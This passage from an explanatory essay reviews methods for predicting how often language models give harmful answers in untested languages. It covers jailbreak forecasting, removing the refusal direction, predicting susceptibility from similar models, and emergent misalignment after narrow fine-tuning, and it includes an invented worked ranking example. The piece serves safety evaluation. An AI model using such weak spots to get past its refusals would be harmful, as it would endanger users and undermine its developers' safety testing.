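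Models trained on only the top 3% of web pages, as ranked by a filter for educational quality, failed 66.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the next worst recipe. Training on such a narrow range of text may have left them less able to recognise harmful requests. However, a recipe that kept the top 10% by a different filter had the lowest failure rate, at 46.4%, so strict filtering doesn't reliably make models less safe.

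The models are also very small by current standards. Chang and colleagues tried two smaller sizes, 150 million and 300 million parameters, and again found that the pretraining run strongly affected which prompts worked. They give no results above a billion parameters, because the comparison requires several complete pretraining runs on the same data. The experiments therefore can't establish whether larger models would fail on more similar prompts, which might happen if they learn the idea of a harmful request more consistently.

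Developers often use small models to choose between datasets. Magnusson and colleagues found that models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two recipes would give the more accurate billion-parameter model in about 80% of comparisons. It's unclear whether this would work for safety. Chang and colleagues tested only one recipe at several sizes, and the smallest models failed on 78% of attempts, compared with 49% for the billion-parameter ones. When models fail on nearly every attempt, it is harder to detect differences in safety between datasets.

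### Forecasting rare failures from tested prompts

Other methods start from the model's behaviour instead of its data. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. A prompt that a model has refused a hundred times may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They estimate that chance for each prompt in a test set and examine how the highest values grow as the set gets larger.

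In Jones and colleagues' formula, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is 10^−6 among 100 prompts and 10^−4 among 1,000. The negative logarithm has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, the highest probability will be 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, among 10,000 prompts and 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60, among 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set instead of using two points.

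Researchers tested this method on Claude models from 2024, using requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

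Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the research, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. An untested language is like a different lake, because Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later prompts are of the same kind. They leave changes of kind to future work. After a test on a thousand Swahili requests, their method can predict how bad the worst Swahili requests are likely to be, but it can't make that prediction without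 the test.

### Mixing in a less safe version of the model

A developer usually has versions of a model with less safety training, or can make one by removing the refusal direction from its activations. Harmful answers are common in such a version, so they are easy to count. The developer can then generate text from a mixture of the two models, scoring each possible next token as

α × (score from the safe model) + (1 − α) × (score from the less safe model)

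and raise α step by step towards 1, where only the safe model is left. When fewer than half the answers are harmful, the logarithm of the rate tends to fall in a roughly straight line as α rises. If the rate is 10% at an α of 0.4, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.8, the forecast for the safe model is 0.01%.

The mixture method was tested on a small model, Qwen3 4B, with harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to predict which of them the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method was as accurate as plain repeated sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses.

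The straight line is an observed pattern and may not hold for other models. The method can also miss failures that the less safe version doesn't share. If the safe model sometimes misreads a harmful request in Hausa as harmless, and the less safe version reads it correctly, the mixture may reveal little about the misreading. Like Jones and colleagues' method, this one requires prompts in the language or subject of interest. Both methods reduce the testing needed in an area, while a coverage ranking is meant to show which areas to test.

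### Predicting from similar models

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predict a new model's failure rate from the known rates of similar models that others have already tested. To find similar models, they send the same prompts to a group of models, convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far apart the models' responses are. They use these distances to make a map on which models that respond alike are close together, and base the prediction on the models near the new one.

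The experiment covered 79 models and repeatedly used 50 of them to predict the other 29. The goal was to identify the quarter of models that failed most often. On the accuracy scale used, random guessing scores about 0.25 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With 50 prompts, the map alone scored 0.87. Combining it with the new model's own failure rate on those prompts raised the score to 0.94. Both results used about 98% fewer prompts than the full test of 2,622.

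The combined estimate shows how quickly a direct sample overtakes a proxy. It has the form

estimate = w × (failure rate in the sample) + (1 − w) × (prediction from similar models)

where Helm and colleagues chose the weight w that worked best on models with known results. With a single prompt, w averaged 11%, so nearly all the useful information came from the other models. With 50 prompts it averaged 73%. They found the map most helpful with five prompts or fewer.

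Harmless prompts were about as useful as a typical category of harmful ones for placing the models on the map, so a tester may not need dangerous requests to get a first estimate. The main results used a judge that looks for refusal phrases, which would be a bad choice in a language where models often give confused replies. But here its rates agreed well with those from a language model judge, with a correlation of 0.86 across the models.

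Helm and colleagues predicted each model's overall failure rate, not its rate in one language. A tester could adapt the method by giving a new model a few requests in Yoruba and comparing its results with those of models already fully tested in Yoruba. This wouldn't work for languages in which nobody has tested any model, because the tester would have no earlier results to use.

### Distance from the training data

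Another idea is to measure how far a prompt is from the training examples instead of counting the examples. Coverage gives one figure for a whole language, while distance could in principle differ for every prompt.

The closest recent work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares distances between activations with how "evil" the model's answers are. It tests different distance measures and also compares distance with how open-ended the prompts are. This matters because open-ended questions give a model more freedom to say something harmful. If they also tend to lie at a particular distance, the type of question could explain a link between distance and bad answers.

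The examples in such experiments also come from a small set used in later training, and researchers know exactly what it contains. Outsiders rarely have a commercial model's training data or activations, so distance is a tool for developers. There is little evidence yet that it can rank untested languages or subjects for developers either.

### A fair test of the fourth premise

None of this work compares a coverage ranking with other methods on areas that were still untested when the ranking was made. A fair test would need to do that, and the problems with earlier studies suggest how to design it.

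The researchers should choose the coverage signal and write down the ranking before they test the model. There are several possible signals and several ways to group languages, so someone who chooses after the test can nearly always find a combination that fits the results. For web text, the signal could be each language's share of a public crawl. Counting safety data takes more care. Onuoha and colleagues warn against relying on a dataset's multilingual totals. They recommend checking where the text in each language came from, who labelled it, whether the labellers agreed and whether other people can obtain it.

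The choice of languages matters as much. Including English and German would make almost any signal look good, because people already expect models to be safer in them. The test should use languages within the lowest tier, where developers need help. It should also include some languages with plenty of web text but little safety data, if the researchers can find any, to separate the effect of web text from that of safety data.

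Native speakers should translate or write the requests. Each harmful request should have a harmless counterpart that uses similar words, because otherwise a model that refuses everything will look safe. The researchers should score how much help an answer gives, not just whether the model refused. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* points out that refusal tests also miss replies in which a model goes along with a user's dangerous assumption.

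People who use a language model to judge harm have to check its accuracy in every language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a test in 28 languages in which judge models did poorly on harm that depends on context, such as subtle bias. It also notes that some safety classifiers now cover up to 119 languages, but much of their multilingual training data is machine-translated from English.

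Judges make large errors even in English. When Chang and colleagues labelled a sample of responses themselves, they agreed with only about half of the failures the judge reported. Correcting for this lowered the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The error was similar enough across their models to leave the main comparisons intact, but it might differ across languages. If the judge reports a 40% failure rate in each of two languages, and people confirm 90% of those failures in one and 50% in the other, the corrected rates are 36% and 20%.

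A few checks per language won't be enough to make that correction. Chang and colleagues checked about 16 responses for each recipe, and the share of failures they confirmed ranged from 1% to 89%, but chance alone could produce that range. Checking 100 reported failures per language would keep the standard error to at most 5 percentage points.

The researchers should also repeat the test on several models, because a weakness in one language could come from the particular pretraining run rather than the data. Ideally they would use several runs on the same data, but few organisations can afford that for large models, so they may have to use models from different companies.

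### Comparing rankings of five languages

The rival rankings should include one by general accuracy and one by a small direct sample of harmful requests. The sample must not reuse requests from the full test, or it would have an unfair advantage. These numbers for five languages are invented to show the calculation:

| Language | Rank by web text (least first) | Accuracy on a general test | Harmful answers to a sample of 20 requests | Harmful answers in the full test |
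|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 31% | 2 | 12% |
| B | 2 | 48% | 7 | 30% |
| C | 3 | 44% | 4 | 22% |
| D | 4 | 60% | 3 | 9% |
| E | 5 | 71% | 0 | 4% |

In the full test, the order from worst to best is B, C, A, D, E. Language A has the least text but isn't the most dangerous, because the model can't answer well in it. The rank correlation between a prediction and the true order is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

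where n is the number of languages and d is the difference between a language's predicted rank and its true rank. The web-text ranking puts A two places too high and B and C one place too low, so Σd² is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Ranking by accuracy, lowest first, gives A, C, B, D, E. This puts A and B two places off each, so Σd² is 8 and ρ is 0.6. The sample gives B, C, D, A, E, which only swaps A and D, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

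A rank correlation of 0.7 is weak evidence when it comes from only five languages. Five languages can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of those orders score 0.7 or more, so a random ranking would reach that score 12% of the time. With 20 languages, it would do so less than once in a thousand tries.

The researchers should also report how many of the worst languages each method finds, because that is what matters to a developer with a limited budget. Suppose the developer can afford to test only two of the five languages fully. Choosing by web text gives A and B, and choosing by accuracy gives A and C, so each finds one of the two worst. Choosing by the sample gives B and C, which are the two worst.

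Coverage could still be useful if combining it with accuracy or the direct sample improved predictions. The researchers could test this by checking whether the combined ranking correlates better with the full test on languages they didn't use to choose the combination.

### When to test directly

Testers can find severe failures with very few requests. If a model gives harmful answers to 30% of requests in a language, ten requests have a 97% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The number of requests needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the failure rate, which is about 150 requests at a rate of 2%.

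For English requests about different subjects, testing the model directly will nearly always take less work than using a proxy. The tester can write the requests and read the replies without a translator, while counting how much training text concerns each subject would take far longer. Using internal scores would also take more work than a direct test, since they require test prompts anyway.

Estimating coverage can take more computing than the safety test. To estimate one model's language mix, Takase and Honda had it generate 100 million tokens. A safety test with 50 harmful requests in each of 100 languages and 500-token answers would generate only 2.5 million tokens.

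Paying native speakers is the expensive part of a multilingual test. If a speaker needs five hours to translate 50 requests and check the replies, testing 100 languages will take 500 hours, and the developer may not find speakers for some languages. Looking up each language's share of the public web takes minutes. This measure of coverage is therefore most useful for deciding which speakers to hire first when the developer can't afford even a small sample in every language.

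Very rare failures also make it impractical to test everything directly. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 requests to find, or three million across 100 languages. The developer would have to concentrate on a few languages and extrapolate within each. Data coverage might help in choosing those languages, but the studies that link low-resource languages to missed refusals mostly measured failure rates of a few percent or more, so it's uncertain whether the same languages are worst for rare failures.

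Once the developer has some replies from the model, they can combine them with the coverage estimate, much as Helm and colleagues combined a small sample with results from similar models. Suppose the coverage estimate is a 20% failure rate in Igbo, but the model gives harmful answers to 2 of 50 requests, or 4%. Helm and colleagues gave the sample an average weight of 73%, which would make the new estimate 8.3%. The right weight for coverage is unknown, but it would probably be lower than the weight for similar models, because a language's share of web text contains no information about the model under test.
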